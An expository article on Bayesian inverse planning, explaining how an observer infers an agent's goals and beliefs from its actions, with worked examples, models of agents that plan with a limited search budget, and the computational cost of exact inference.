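# Inferring an Agent's Goals and World Model with Limited Computation: Bayesian Inverse Planning and Sampling

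## How actions become evidence about goals and world models

Inverse planning is a method for inferring an agent's goals from its actions. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. For each goal the agent might have, an observer simulates how an agent with that goal would plan, works out how probable the observed actions would then be, and raises or lowers the probability of the goal accordingly. Psychologists use the method to model how people understand one another, and engineers use it in machines that assist people without first asking what they want.

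An agent acts on its beliefs about the world, which can be wrong. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe Harold, a student who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. The obvious explanation is that Harold wants a book and wrongly believes the library opens on Sundays. He might instead be almost sure that it is closed, but need the book so badly that a small chance that it is open justifies the walk. If he is carrying a book due back the next day, he probably knows the library is closed and has come to use the drop box. The same walk fits all of these explanations, so the observer has to weigh combinations of goal and belief.

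### States, actions, goals and plans

A state is a description of everything relevant about a situation at one moment. An action takes the agent from one state to another, and chance sometimes affects which state comes next. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses simple mazes seen from above. The state consists of the positions of the walls, the goal objects and the agent, and the agent can stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. A straight move costs one unit and a diagonal move costs √2. Waiting also costs one unit, which gives the agent a reason to keep going until it arrives. Golf can be described in the same way. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, chance affects where the ball lands, and every stroke costs one.

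The simplest kind of goal is a state that the agent wants to bring about. A reward function is more general because it assigns a number to every state, so it can represent an agent that wants several things to different degrees. A plan is a course of action towards the goal, and an optimal plan has the lowest expected cost. When actions have uncertain results, a plan has to cover every state the agent might reach, and is usually called a policy. States, actions, the probability of each outcome, and the costs or rewards together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a planning problem.

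### What the agent believes and how things are

The agent plans with a world model, which consists of its beliefs about its current state and about what each action does. The observer may be unsure of both this model and the world itself, and resolving one uncertainty need not resolve the other.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people an animated student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. From his office he can see a Korean truck close by. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the far side, turns back and eats at the Korean one. The viewers, who could see both trucks throughout, judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although none had come that day. An observer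 who assumed the student knew where the trucks were could explain the detour only as a mistake, because he would otherwise have gone straight to the Korean truck.

An observer who lacks facts about the world can sometimes learn them from another agent's actions. In a treasure-hunt game from *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a player needs an amulet and does not know which of several wizards has it, but knows that the other player knows. Watching where the other player walks can reveal the right wizard, but only if that player's goal requires the same amulet, so the observer still has to infer the goal. In Ying and colleagues' everyday example, a friend is worth following to a restaurant only if she is hungry and knows a good one.

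An observer who knows neither can still learn something about both. In the food-truck story, someone who cannot see behind the building can conclude that a truck is probably parked there if the student goes to look and does not come back. To infer this, the observer must assume something about what the student can see from each position, because the facts affect the student's beliefs only through what he perceives.

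### Bayes' rule for a goal and a world model together

Before watching, the observer gives each goal hypothesis g a prior probability P(g) and each candidate world model m a prior probability P(m). The likelihood is the probability of the observed actions if a given g and m were true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a combination after the observations is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood:

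P(g, m | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(m) × P(a₁ | s₁, g, m) × P(a₂ | s₂, g, m) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g, m)

Here a₁ is the first action, s₁ is the state in which the agent took it, and so on up to step T. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": the observer computes the right-hand side for every combination and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The outcome is the joint posterior. To get the probability of a goal alone, the observer adds up its entries across all the world models:

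P(g | actions) = Σ_m P(g, m | actions)

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same step for mental states in general, finding the probability of any one of them by summing over all the others.

The formula multiplies P(g) by P(m), which treats the agent's goal and beliefs as independent before any actions are observed. This is doubtful for people who choose goals they think they can achieve. Multiplying the action probabilities together also assumes that each choice depends only on the current state, the goal and the world model. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), justify this by supposing that the agent follows a fixed policy. The formula also keeps m constant, whereas the student in the food-truck story learns something when he rounds the building. To cover such cases, Baker and colleagues, in the 2017 work, added one factor for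 what the agent perceives in each situation and another for how it revises its beliefs.

An action is evidence only to the extent that the hypotheses assign it different probabilities. If an agent would be equally likely to take a step whether its goal was A or B, seeing the step doesn't change the relative probability of the two goals. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the term "critical decision points" for states in which policies for different goals prescribe different actions, and a robot can best learn a person's goal by observing what the person does in those states.

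How strongly an action points to a goal also depends on what else the agent could have done. In one of the 2009 mazes, a wall stood between the agent and two goals, A and B, and the route around the wall was close to the shortest path to either. Sixteen participants rated the two goals about equally likely until the agent had passed the wall and turned. In another version, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. The agent took the same path around the wall, but participants gave B a much lower probability from early on, since an agent heading for B would have used the gap.

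Even weak evidence adds up over many steps, because the likelihoods multiply. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) applies the formula, without the world-model term, to people steering a cursor towards one of several targets. Across 194 test movements, the inferred target was correct 74.6 per cent of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2 per cent after half and 98.7 per cent after three quarters. Reaching for a visible target is an easy case, since observer and agent have the same view of the screen.

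### Coffee or tea

A small example shows how uncertainty about an agent's world model affects inference about its goal. An agent wants either coffee or tea, and the observer gives each a prior probability of 0.5. The observer assigns probability 0.8 to the agent believing that coffee is on the left and tea on the right, and 0.2 to it believing the reverse. Whichever drink it wants, with probability 0.9 the agent walks towards the side where it believes that drink is, and otherwise it walks the other way. The observer then sees the agent walk left.

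| Goal | Agent believes coffee is on the | Prior | Probability of walking left | Product | Joint posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | left | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Coffee | right | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tea | left | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Tea | right | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by 0.50 gives the joint posterior. The probability that the agent wants coffee is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. An observer who was certain that the agent believed coffee was on the left would have put this probability at 0.90. Most of the gap comes from the possibility that the agent wants tea and believes the drinks are the other way round, which that observer rules out.

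The calculation uses the observer's probabilities for what the agent believes, not the drinks' actual locations. Suppose two observers watch the agent walk left, and both can see that coffee is on the right. If one assumes that the agent knows this too, that observer gives tea a probability of 0.9 as the agent's goal. If the other keeps the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the agent's beliefs, the probability that the goal is coffee stays at 0.74.

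The walk alone does not change the probabilities of the world models, since the two rows in which the agent believes coffee is on the left still add up to 0.80. But it does make the probability of each goal depend on what the agent believes. If the observer now learned from another source that the agent believed coffee was on the right, the probability that the goal is coffee would drop from 0.74 to 0.10 (0.02 out of 0.20). Before the walk, the same information would have left it at 0.5. The observer therefore has to keep the whole table instead of separate lists of probabilities for goals and world models.

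If the agent goes left again the next day, with the same goal and beliefs, the probability that it wants coffee rises only to 0.79. Further walks never raise it above 0.80, because a coffee drinker with one belief behaves exactly like a tea drinker with the opposite belief. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives general limits on predicting an agent in new environments from its behaviour alone.

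### Where the action probabilities come from

The 0.9 in the example was a stipulation. In real applications the observer usually derives such numbers from the costs of the agent's options by means of the Boltzmann choice rule, under which better actions are exponentially more probable. Ying and colleagues use it in this form:

P(a | s, g, m) = exp(−β C(a)) / Σ_a′ exp(−β C(a′))

C(a) is the lowest cost of any plan for goal g that begins with action a, calculated using the agent's own world model m. The denominator sums over all the actions open to the agent so that their probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the action with the lowest C(a). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks that action.

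Suppose the two drinks are three steps away, one on either side. Reaching the desired drink takes three steps if the agent sets off in the correct direction, and five if it first takes one step the wrong way. The rule depends only on this difference of two steps, and with β = 1.1 it gives the correct direction a probability of 0.9. Doubling β to 2.2 raises the probability to 0.99, and a single walk to the left is then as strong evidence about the goal as two such walks were before.

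The choice of β therefore determines how much the observer infers from a detour. One inefficient step can nearly rule out a goal if β is high, but almost any path fits almost any goal fairly well if β is low. Researchers usually fit β to data. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* obtained β = 10 from 1,968 recorded cursor movements, while the best values in two of the 2009 maze experiments were 2 and 5. These values cannot be compared across studies, because β multiplies a cost and each study measures cost in its own units.

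C(a), the cost of everything the agent would still have to do after taking action a, takes the most computation. The observer can learn it only by solving the agent's planning problem, at least approximately, for each goal hypothesis under each world model, since a different belief about the walls or the drinks means a different problem. This is why the observer simulates a planner. Ying and colleagues use A* search, a standard algorithm for finding cheapest paths. Ramachandran and Amir must compute the value of every action under the best possible policy for each reward function they consider, which they call "an expensive operation".

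Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), tested how the choice of planner affects inference. In one test, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and inferring the word took 40 planner runs, two for each word. With a planner that guarantees optimal plans, each inference took between 20 and 35 minutes on average, depending on how many actions the observer had seen, and the true word was always among the most probable. A greedy planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but it put the true word among the most probable only 73 per cent of the time when all the actions were visible, and never when only a tenth were. These times are for 2010 computers, but the tradeoff between speed and accuracy is general, because an observer who plans carelessly on the agent's behalf gets the likelihoods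 wrong.

An observer could estimate action probabilities without a planner by using a large record of past behaviour, but such a record is of little help in a new maze, where a planner can make predictions at once. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to estimate the probabilities. A shortcut that needs much less computation is to guess that the agent wants whatever it has just moved towards. This works about as well as inverse planning when the agent takes a single direct path to a fixed goal.

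In the third of their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues chose cases where the shortcut should fail. They showed 23 people an agent that either did or did not repeatedly pass through the same spot on the way to its goal, and asked which route it would take from a new starting point. Predictions from inverse planning with intermediate goals correlated with people's answers at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the shortcut. The correlation was −0.03 for inverse planning restricted to a single final goal, because it always predicted the direct route. Inverse planning therefore needed a suitable list of goals to match people's answers. The experiment used few participants and simple mazes, and it tested whether the method matches human judgement, not whether either is right about an agent.

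The Boltzmann rule represents an agent that knows how good every option is but sometimes chooses a worse one by mistake. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) object in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that the rule ignores how hard planning is, and that an agent that can do only a little search before it acts makes a different kind of mistake.

### Origins in three fields

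Inverse planning has roots in machine learning, cognitive science and automated planning. Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to collect reward, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward from the agent's behaviour. Early algorithms returned a single reward function, but Ramachandran and Amir argued in 2007 that there is usually too little information to identify just one. In their example, an agent keeps returning to one state, from which chance either moves it to one of two others or leaves it in place. A high reward at any of the three states would explain this behaviour. They therefore inferred a probability distribution over reward functions, using a Boltzmann-type likelihood. They also proved that an earlier algorithm is a special case of theirs, because when given a complete and optimal policy it returns the most probable reward function under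 one particular prior.

Philosophers and developmental researchers had long held that people, including infants, expect an agent to pursue its goals efficiently. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned that expectation into a probabilistic model of an agent and inverted the model to infer goals. In their 2009 article, they ran three experiments to compare human judgements with several versions of the model that allowed different kinds of goal.

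In automated planning, this problem was called plan recognition, and programs mostly solved it by matching actions against a handwritten library of plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a general planner. They kept every goal for which some optimal plan contained the observed actions and discarded the rest. This rule can discard an agent's true goal if the agent wanders. In an example from their 2010 paper, an agent crosses an 11 by 11 grid towards one of six goals. Its path is not part of an optimal plan for any of them, so the 2009 rule would discard all six.

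The 2010 paper replaces this rule with probabilities. For each goal, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not. The likelihood falls exponentially with the difference in cost. After six steps on the grid, the observed path adds 3.2 units to the cost of reaching goal A but only 0.8 to the cost of reaching goal C. With β = 1, the likelihoods are about 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so C is ahead. By step 11, the leading goal is E, the agent's actual destination.

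In all of this early work, the agent's world model matched the facts. Ramachandran and Amir took the workings of the environment as given, and Ramírez and Geffner assumed that agent and observer both knew the starting state completely. In 2009, Baker and colleagues let their agents see the whole maze, partly because optimal planning with incomplete information is computationally intractable. Two years later they dropped this assumption and inferred beliefs and desires jointly, using an approximate planner. For comparison, they ran an observer model that assumes the agent knows where everything is, and it matched people's judgements substantially less well than joint inference did. Joint inference takes more computation because every additional world model adds a planning problem for each goal.

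## Modelling an agent that plans with limited computation

An agent that runs out of time to plan follows its plan exactly, but the plan is poor because the search stopped too soon. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule treats the resulting mistakes as random error and can infer the wrong goal.

### Why random error is a poor model of limited search

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives an example of how a model can fail when it ignores how hard planning is. An agent prefers an orange star to a blue one. In a maze where both are easy to find, it walks to the orange star. In a second maze, the orange star is no further away but the route to it is harder to work out, and the agent settles for the blue one. The cost C(a) of each option is the same in both mazes, so the Boltzmann rule predicts the same behaviour in both.

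Two further problems appear in a puzzle that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Doors, Keys and Gems. An agent walks through a maze to collect a red, yellow or blue gem. Locked doors block some corridors, and each key works only once. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem. It picks up a key, ignores a second one and opens a door, then has to go back for the second key because another door blocks its path. An observer using the Boltzmann rule still gave the yellow gem a high probability after the agent turned back.

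The reason is that the rule makes undoing one's own steps fairly probable. As in the coffee and tea example, a step the wrong way adds only two to the cost of reaching the goal. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, fitted the rule to people's judgements about the same puzzle and obtained β = 0.125. If the agent can only go forward or back, this value gives a step back a probability of 0.44, and five steps forward in a row are only 3.5 times as probable as five steps back. Raising β to 2 cuts the probability of a step back to 0.02, but makes the inference overreact to single stray steps. Whatever the value of β, the rule treats a walk back to fetch a key as a series of separate errors.

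The problem is worse when the agent reaches a dead end. Suppose it uses its last key on the wrong door and can no longer reach the gem it wants. C(a) for opening that door is infinite, so the rule gives the action zero probability, and an observer who applied it strictly would conclude that the agent never wanted the gem. In one such run, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' Boltzmann observer wrongly gave the red gem the highest probability, and its probabilities stopped changing once every gem was out of reach. They also tested a version of Ramírez and Geffner's method, which compares the costs of complete plans. After the failure, this method gave all three gems the same probability because it assumes that the agent can always still reach its goal.

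### A planner with a budget

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead place the errors in the planning. Their agent first draws a planning budget b, the maximum number of states it will examine before it acts. The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution:

P(b) = [(b + r − 1)! / (b! (r − 1)!)] × (1 − q)^r × q^b

The parameters r and q describe the agent's persistence. At each point in the search, the agent carries on with probability q and otherwise considers giving up. It stops when it has considered giving up r times. The average budget is rq/(1 − q) states, or 38 for the values used in the paper's main tests, r = 2 and q = 0.95. At these values, about one search in ten examines fewer than 10 states and about one in thirty examines more than 100. This distribution reflects the assumption that people seldom make very short plans, which are of little use, or very long ones, which take too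 much effort.

The agent spends its budget on a randomised version of A* search. The search keeps a list of states that the agent could reach. To expand a state means to work out where each possible action would lead from there and to add the results to the list. Each state s on the list has an estimated total cost for the goal g:

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting from the agent's present position to s, and h(s, g) is a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining cost from s to the goal. Ordinary A* always expands the state with the lowest f. In the randomised version, the probability of expanding a state is

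P(expand s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g)/γ)

This has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, but it applies to the next step of the search rather than the next action. As the parameter γ grows, the search comes closer to picking states at random. If two states differ by 2 in f, the worse one has a 2 per cent chance of being picked before the better one when γ = 0.5, and practically no chance when γ = 0.1.

The search ends when it reaches the goal or uses up the budget. If the budget runs out first, the path to the last expanded state becomes the agent's partial plan. That state probably lies in a promising direction if the heuristic is good and γ is low, but the goal may still be far away.

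The agent then carries out the partial plan. It plans again only when the plan ends or when it reaches a state it did not plan for, and each time it draws a new budget. Replanning lets it recover from some accidents and some errors in its world model. In one illustration, the agent carries out a two-action plan, then searches again on the third step and adds three more actions.

The model represents how much an agent searches separately from how good its heuristic is. An agent with a good heuristic may search very little, while one with a poor heuristic can still find the right answer after a long search. The heuristic also gives the agent a reason to move towards a goal that lies beyond the reach of its search. Some earlier models of short-sighted agents ignored all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, so an agent had no reason to move towards a more distant goal.

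For the observer, the agent's plans are now hidden quantities alongside its goal. The likelihood of a goal is a sum over the plans the agent might have made:

P(actions | g) = Σ_plans P(plans | g) × P(actions | plans)

In the 2020 version, the agent always follows its plan, so all the randomness is in the first factor. Five steps back to fetch a key can therefore count as one decision to replan. They are also strong evidence against the yellow gem being the goal, since an agent heading for it would rarely make such a plan.

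### A run that ends at a locked door

In the failed run, the agent wants the blue gem, which lies behind more than one door. It picks up a key and walks past the door to the red gem. At step 19 it turns away from two more keys at the bottom of the maze. At step 21 it uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem and cannot go any further.

A simplified maze shows how limited search produces this mistake. The gem is five squares ahead of the agent, with two locked doors in between, and the agent holds one key. Behind the agent, a third locked door leads to a storeroom, where two keys lie two squares from the agent. Opening a door or picking up a key takes no extra time. The heuristic h is the number of squares to the gem, ignoring doors. The agent should use its key to open the storeroom, collect the two keys there and then open both doors to the gem, which takes nine steps.

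| State the search can expand | Cost so far, c | Estimated remaining cost, h | Total, f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting square, one key | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One square ahead, one key | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Through the first door to the gem, no keys | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| In front of the second door to the gem, no keys | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Inside the storeroom door, no keys | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| At the end of the storeroom, two keys | 2 | 7 | 9 |

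Each step towards the gem adds one to c and takes one from h, so f stays at 5. Each step into the storeroom adds one to both, so f rises by 2. When γ is low, the search therefore explores the states towards the gem first. If the budget runs out after three or four states, the partial plan leads through the first door, and the agent uses its only key there. When it plans again, it has no key for either of the remaining doors. A budget of 17 states is enough to find the nine-step plan, because the search exhausts the states towards the gem and then explores the storeroom. In a larger maze with branching corridors, even much larger budgets can run out before the search reaches the storeroom.

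An observer who simulates this agent expects it to open the first door if it wants the gem, even though opening that door puts the gem out of reach. In the actual run, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer ruled out the red gem as the goal when the agent passed that gem's door, and had settled on the blue gem by the time the agent used its key.

### Why limited search can be cheaper to simulate

An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule has to find the best complete plan for every goal hypothesis, even though the agent may never have worked out any of them. Vikash Mansinghka, one of Zhi-Xuan's co-authors, says in MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* that to infer people's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do". The observer can instead search only as far as the agent might have, and search again only when the agent has taken more steps than the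 simulated plans cover.

The Doors, Keys and Gems puzzle has about 100,000 states. An observer that considers ten possible plans for each of the three gems, with an average budget of 38 states per plan, examines at most about 1,140 states per round of planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm visited about 2,100 states per run in total. Their Boltzmann observer, which had to evaluate states throughout the maze, was still far from a usable answer after 250,000 updates.

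The observer saves computation only if the agent's computation budget is small. If the agent searches through millions of positions before each move, an observer who simulates it faithfully must search through millions too. The observer also can't see which plan the agent made, so must simulate several random searches for each possible goal, while the agent ran only one search in total.

Researchers can also limit planning to reduce their own computation, without meaning the limit to describe the agent. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) infers drivers' preferences from their routes, on road networks with hundreds of millions of states. Its planning horizon sets the balance between a deterministic planner that needs little computation and a model of random choice that is more robust but needs more. The complete system, which also reduced computation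 in other ways, improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Inferring how much an agent searches

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose r and q in advance. Jacob and colleagues instead infer the budget from the agent's behaviour, together with its goal. They call the result a latent inference budget model, "latent" meaning that nobody observes the budget directly. The probability of an action is an average over the possible budgets:

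P(a | s, g) = Σ_b P(b) × P(a | s, g, b)

Running a separate search for each budget would take a lot of computation. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and return a usable answer. If the observer records the action the search would return after each round, one 20-round search covers every budget from 1 to 20 rounds. The method then looks for the single combination of rewards and budget probabilities that best fits the data, so it does not produce a full joint posterior.

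The first test used five simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly, whereas the values of β fitted under a Boltzmann model did not differ significantly between the agents. The method predicted the next move correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the Boltzmann model and 16 per cent for a model that always looked 20 steps ahead. The conditions were ideal because the simulated agents followed the model that the observer assumed. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, so the method learned how far the agents looked ahead more reliably than it learned their rewards.

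They also studied people playing a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player would interpret or choose words. Across 46,994 rounds, the weakest players' descriptions fitted a model that takes words literally, and stronger players sometimes took the listener into account. The budget model predicted the intended colour hardly better than a Boltzmann model did. Its accuracy was 84.0 per cent against 83.9 when players were grouped by skill, and slightly lower than the Boltzmann model's when rounds were grouped by difficulty.

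The results for chess were similar. MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior* traces the idea of inferring budgets to studies of chess players, who spend less time on simple moves. Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations, and defined the budget as the number of positions added to the tree. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. With players grouped by rating, the model predicted 44.17 per cent of moves, compared with 43.77 per cent for a rival model that varied how the search explored but not how long it ran. This experiment shows that budgets inferred from human play are meaningful, but it does not test whether knowing the budget helps to infer a goal, because the goal in chess is known in advance.

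One budget distribution per player may still be too simple. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people planned less far ahead under time pressure and stopped exploring an option further when it risked a large loss. Its method learns a single reward function and several policies, each of which plans a different number of steps ahead to maximise that reward. For people crossing a simulated road, the policies planned 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps ahead. The method also estimates how probable each depth is in the current situation.

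Kim and colleagues compared this with a standard method that assumes planning without a depth limit. On new episodes, accuracy in predicting actions rose from 54.9 to 64.7 per cent for 52 people crossing the road, and from 62.9 to 71.8 per cent for 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. The inferred depths also correlated with participants' own reports of anxiety and impulsive movement. But nobody knows how far ahead the participants planned, and a mixture of several policies can fit behaviour more flexibly than a single one.

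Planning depth also varies between tasks. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reports that a model looking one move ahead fitted people's play in unfamiliar games slightly better than one looking three moves ahead. The difference largely disappeared towards the end of a game, when fewer moves remained. Earlier research on another board game estimated that people search four to six moves deep, counting both players' moves, and that experts search deeper. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that language models searched considerably less deeply in the same game. A computation budget estimated for one agent in one task may therefore be inaccurate for another agent or task.

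### Confused goals, misguided plans and slips

Limited search explains why someone might leave home without their keys, but not why they might misspell a word they know or drop something. Alanqary and colleagues extended the budgeted model to cover such mistakes. At each step, the agent has a small probability of confusing its goal with a similar one. If it has already done so, it instead has a small probability of noticing and returning to the original goal. It also has a small probability of carrying out a different action from the one it planned. Poor plans still result from the limited search budget.

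The first experiment used the gem puzzle. Twenty people recruited online watched 16 animated runs and, whenever the animation paused, chose the gem or gems they thought the agent most probably wanted. Some runs were optimal. In others, the agent made a few wrong moves, had to go back for a key, or made its goal permanently unreachable. The analysis left out two participants who had failed comprehension questions or scored too low. The model did not include goal confusion here, because the goals were too simple to mix up.

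In one run, the agent used a key on the first of two doors to the red gem when it should have collected two more keys first. As soon as the door opened, participants identified red as the goal, although they knew that the agent could no longer reach it. The budgeted model also identified red. The Boltzmann model lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, the only gem that the agent could reach without keys. Across all 16 runs, the budgeted model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.87 with the participants' average answers, the highest of any model tested. Models with only random action errors did slightly better on the runs with false steps, but much worse on those with poor plans.

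The second experiment adapted Ramírez and Geffner's test with lettered blocks, using five possible words. The analysis included 27 of the 32 participants, each of whom watched 10 of 16 runs. In one run, the agent spelled "paer" before correcting it to "pear". Participants and the model with goal confusion both identified the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the stack. The Boltzmann model gave more probability to words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model again had the highest correlation with people's answers, at 0.86. The Boltzmann model did well even on runs with poor plans, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which are easy to explain as slips.

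In both experiments, the best fit had r = 2 and q = 0.9, which gives an average budget of 18 states. The best γ was 0.5 for the gems and 0.02 for the blocks, so the fitted randomness of the search differed between the two puzzles. Alanqary and colleagues chose these values to maximise the correlations, although the full model also did better than the alternative models under most other settings. They also designed the runs to contain particular mistakes, so the experiments do not measure how often such mistakes occur in ordinary behaviour.

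People could infer an agent's goal despite a mistake without consciously recognising the mistake. When asked afterwards about runs that contained one, 81 per cent noticed it in the gem puzzle and 70 per cent in the block puzzle. They correctly identified slips of action only 20 per cent of the time.

### Guessing the planning algorithm

An observer using the budgeted model has to assume a search algorithm, a heuristic and a level of randomness. Reviewers of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper objected that nobody knows these things about a person. People may use heuristics quite unlike those in planning software, or be able to keep only a few options in mind. *More Than Irrational* (2025) has since inferred an agent's memory limit rather than assuming it. A practised person may hardly search at all, because they have learned from experience which positions are good.

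One reviewer also called the evaluation circular, because the same model both generated and interpreted the imperfect behaviour. An observer who assumed breadth-first search, which examines all nearby states before more distant ones, might do badly with an agent that follows one path as far as it goes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues responded with tests on five human participants and on planners that differed from the one the observer assumed. Accuracy fell for some of these mismatches but not others.

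Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of an agent's biases harms reward inference. They simulated agents with various biases, so they knew each agent's true rewards, and computed the posterior over rewards under correct and incorrect models. An observer who treated a biased agent as merely noisy could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. An observer using the Boltzmann rule concludes that the larger reward cannot be worth much more to the agent than the nearby one.

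An approximately correct model was often good enough. An observer who knew that the agent was short-sighted, but not by how much, usually did better than one using the Boltzmann rule. This was true even when the observer assumed that the agent gradually discounted later rewards, but the agent actually ignored all rewards after a fixed number of steps. These results weaken the reviewers' objection, but they come from small simulated problems. Gradual discounting is also much more similar to a fixed horizon than one search algorithm may be to another.

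Chan and colleagues also found that a short-sighted agent can reveal more about its goals than a far-sighted one, if the observer models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever one it had, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver that planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if its reward function gave enough weight to speed. Watching this driver gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the reward function.

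Some researchers who worked on the budgeted model still use the Boltzmann rule. The treasure-hunt model of Ying and colleagues uses it, and *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) applies it to an agent that knows the true state of the world. The rule needs only plan costs and a value for β, so the observer does not have to guess how the agent searches.

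## How the hypotheses multiply and what is provably hard

An observer who wants the exact posterior has to simulate the agent's planning under every hypothesis. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, state how much computation this takes when the agent's world model is known. If there are G possible goals, and the agent takes T steps and does at most B units of search at each step, the computation is of order G × B × T.

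This is manageable if the list of goals is short, since doubling the list only doubles the work. In the 2024 study, people guessed which English word an agent was spelling with lettered blocks. Nine to eleven blocks can spell about 150 to 800 words. With 800 words, ten actions and the study's budget of B = 100, exact inference takes at most 800,000 units of search, which is little for a computer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran exact inference over every possible word as a benchmark.

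### Counting worlds and combined goals

The computation needed grows much faster when the observer does not know what the agent believes. Suppose the observer is uncertain about n yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of n doors is locked. There are 2ⁿ possible worlds, and the agent might believe it is in any of them. Pairing every goal with every world multiplies the computation for exact inference by up to 2ⁿ. The table assumes ten goals, a budget of 100, ten steps and a computer that does a million units of search per second.

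| Uncertain facts, n | Possible worlds, 2ⁿ | Units of search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 320,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 million | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10 billion | 2.9 hours |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 11,000 trillion | 350 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more facts in the same time.

The multiplier is often smaller than 2ⁿ. The observer can ignore a door that the agent would not use on the way to any goal, because it has no effect on the agent's plans. An observer who knows that exactly three of 40 doors are locked needs to consider only 9,880 worlds. But the multiplier is larger if the agent can be unsure of some facts. If the agent can believe that a door is locked, believe that it is open, or be unsure, there are 3ⁿ world models, or about 3.5 billion for 20 doors.

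Goals with several parts multiply in the same way. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) describes a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble. He searches the kitchen, rejects a sour apple and eats a candy bar. He may be very hungry, fairly hungry or a little hungry, and he may or may not want something sweet, which makes six combinations. With k goals that each have v possible values, there are vᵏ combinations. Twenty yes-or-no wishes give more than a million, and pairing them with 20 uncertain facts gives more than a trillion hypotheses.

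### When many hypotheses are easy to handle

Inference can be fast even when there are many hypotheses, because the observer may not need to examine them one by one. In one of Baker and colleagues' 2009 models, the agent can change its goal at any step. With three possible goals and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of goals. But each goal depends directly only on the one before it, so the observer can go through the steps in order and, for each possible current goal, keep only the most probable sequence that leads to it. Each step after the first requires nine comparisons, for a total of 171.

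Blokpoel showed that efficient methods exist for all three kinds of goal in the 2009 models: a fixed goal, a changing goal, and a fixed goal with changing subgoals. The running time of the best-known methods is exponential in the treewidth of the network of variables, but not in the number of steps. The treewidth is roughly the number of variables that an algorithm has to consider together, and in these models it is at most 5, however long the agent acts.

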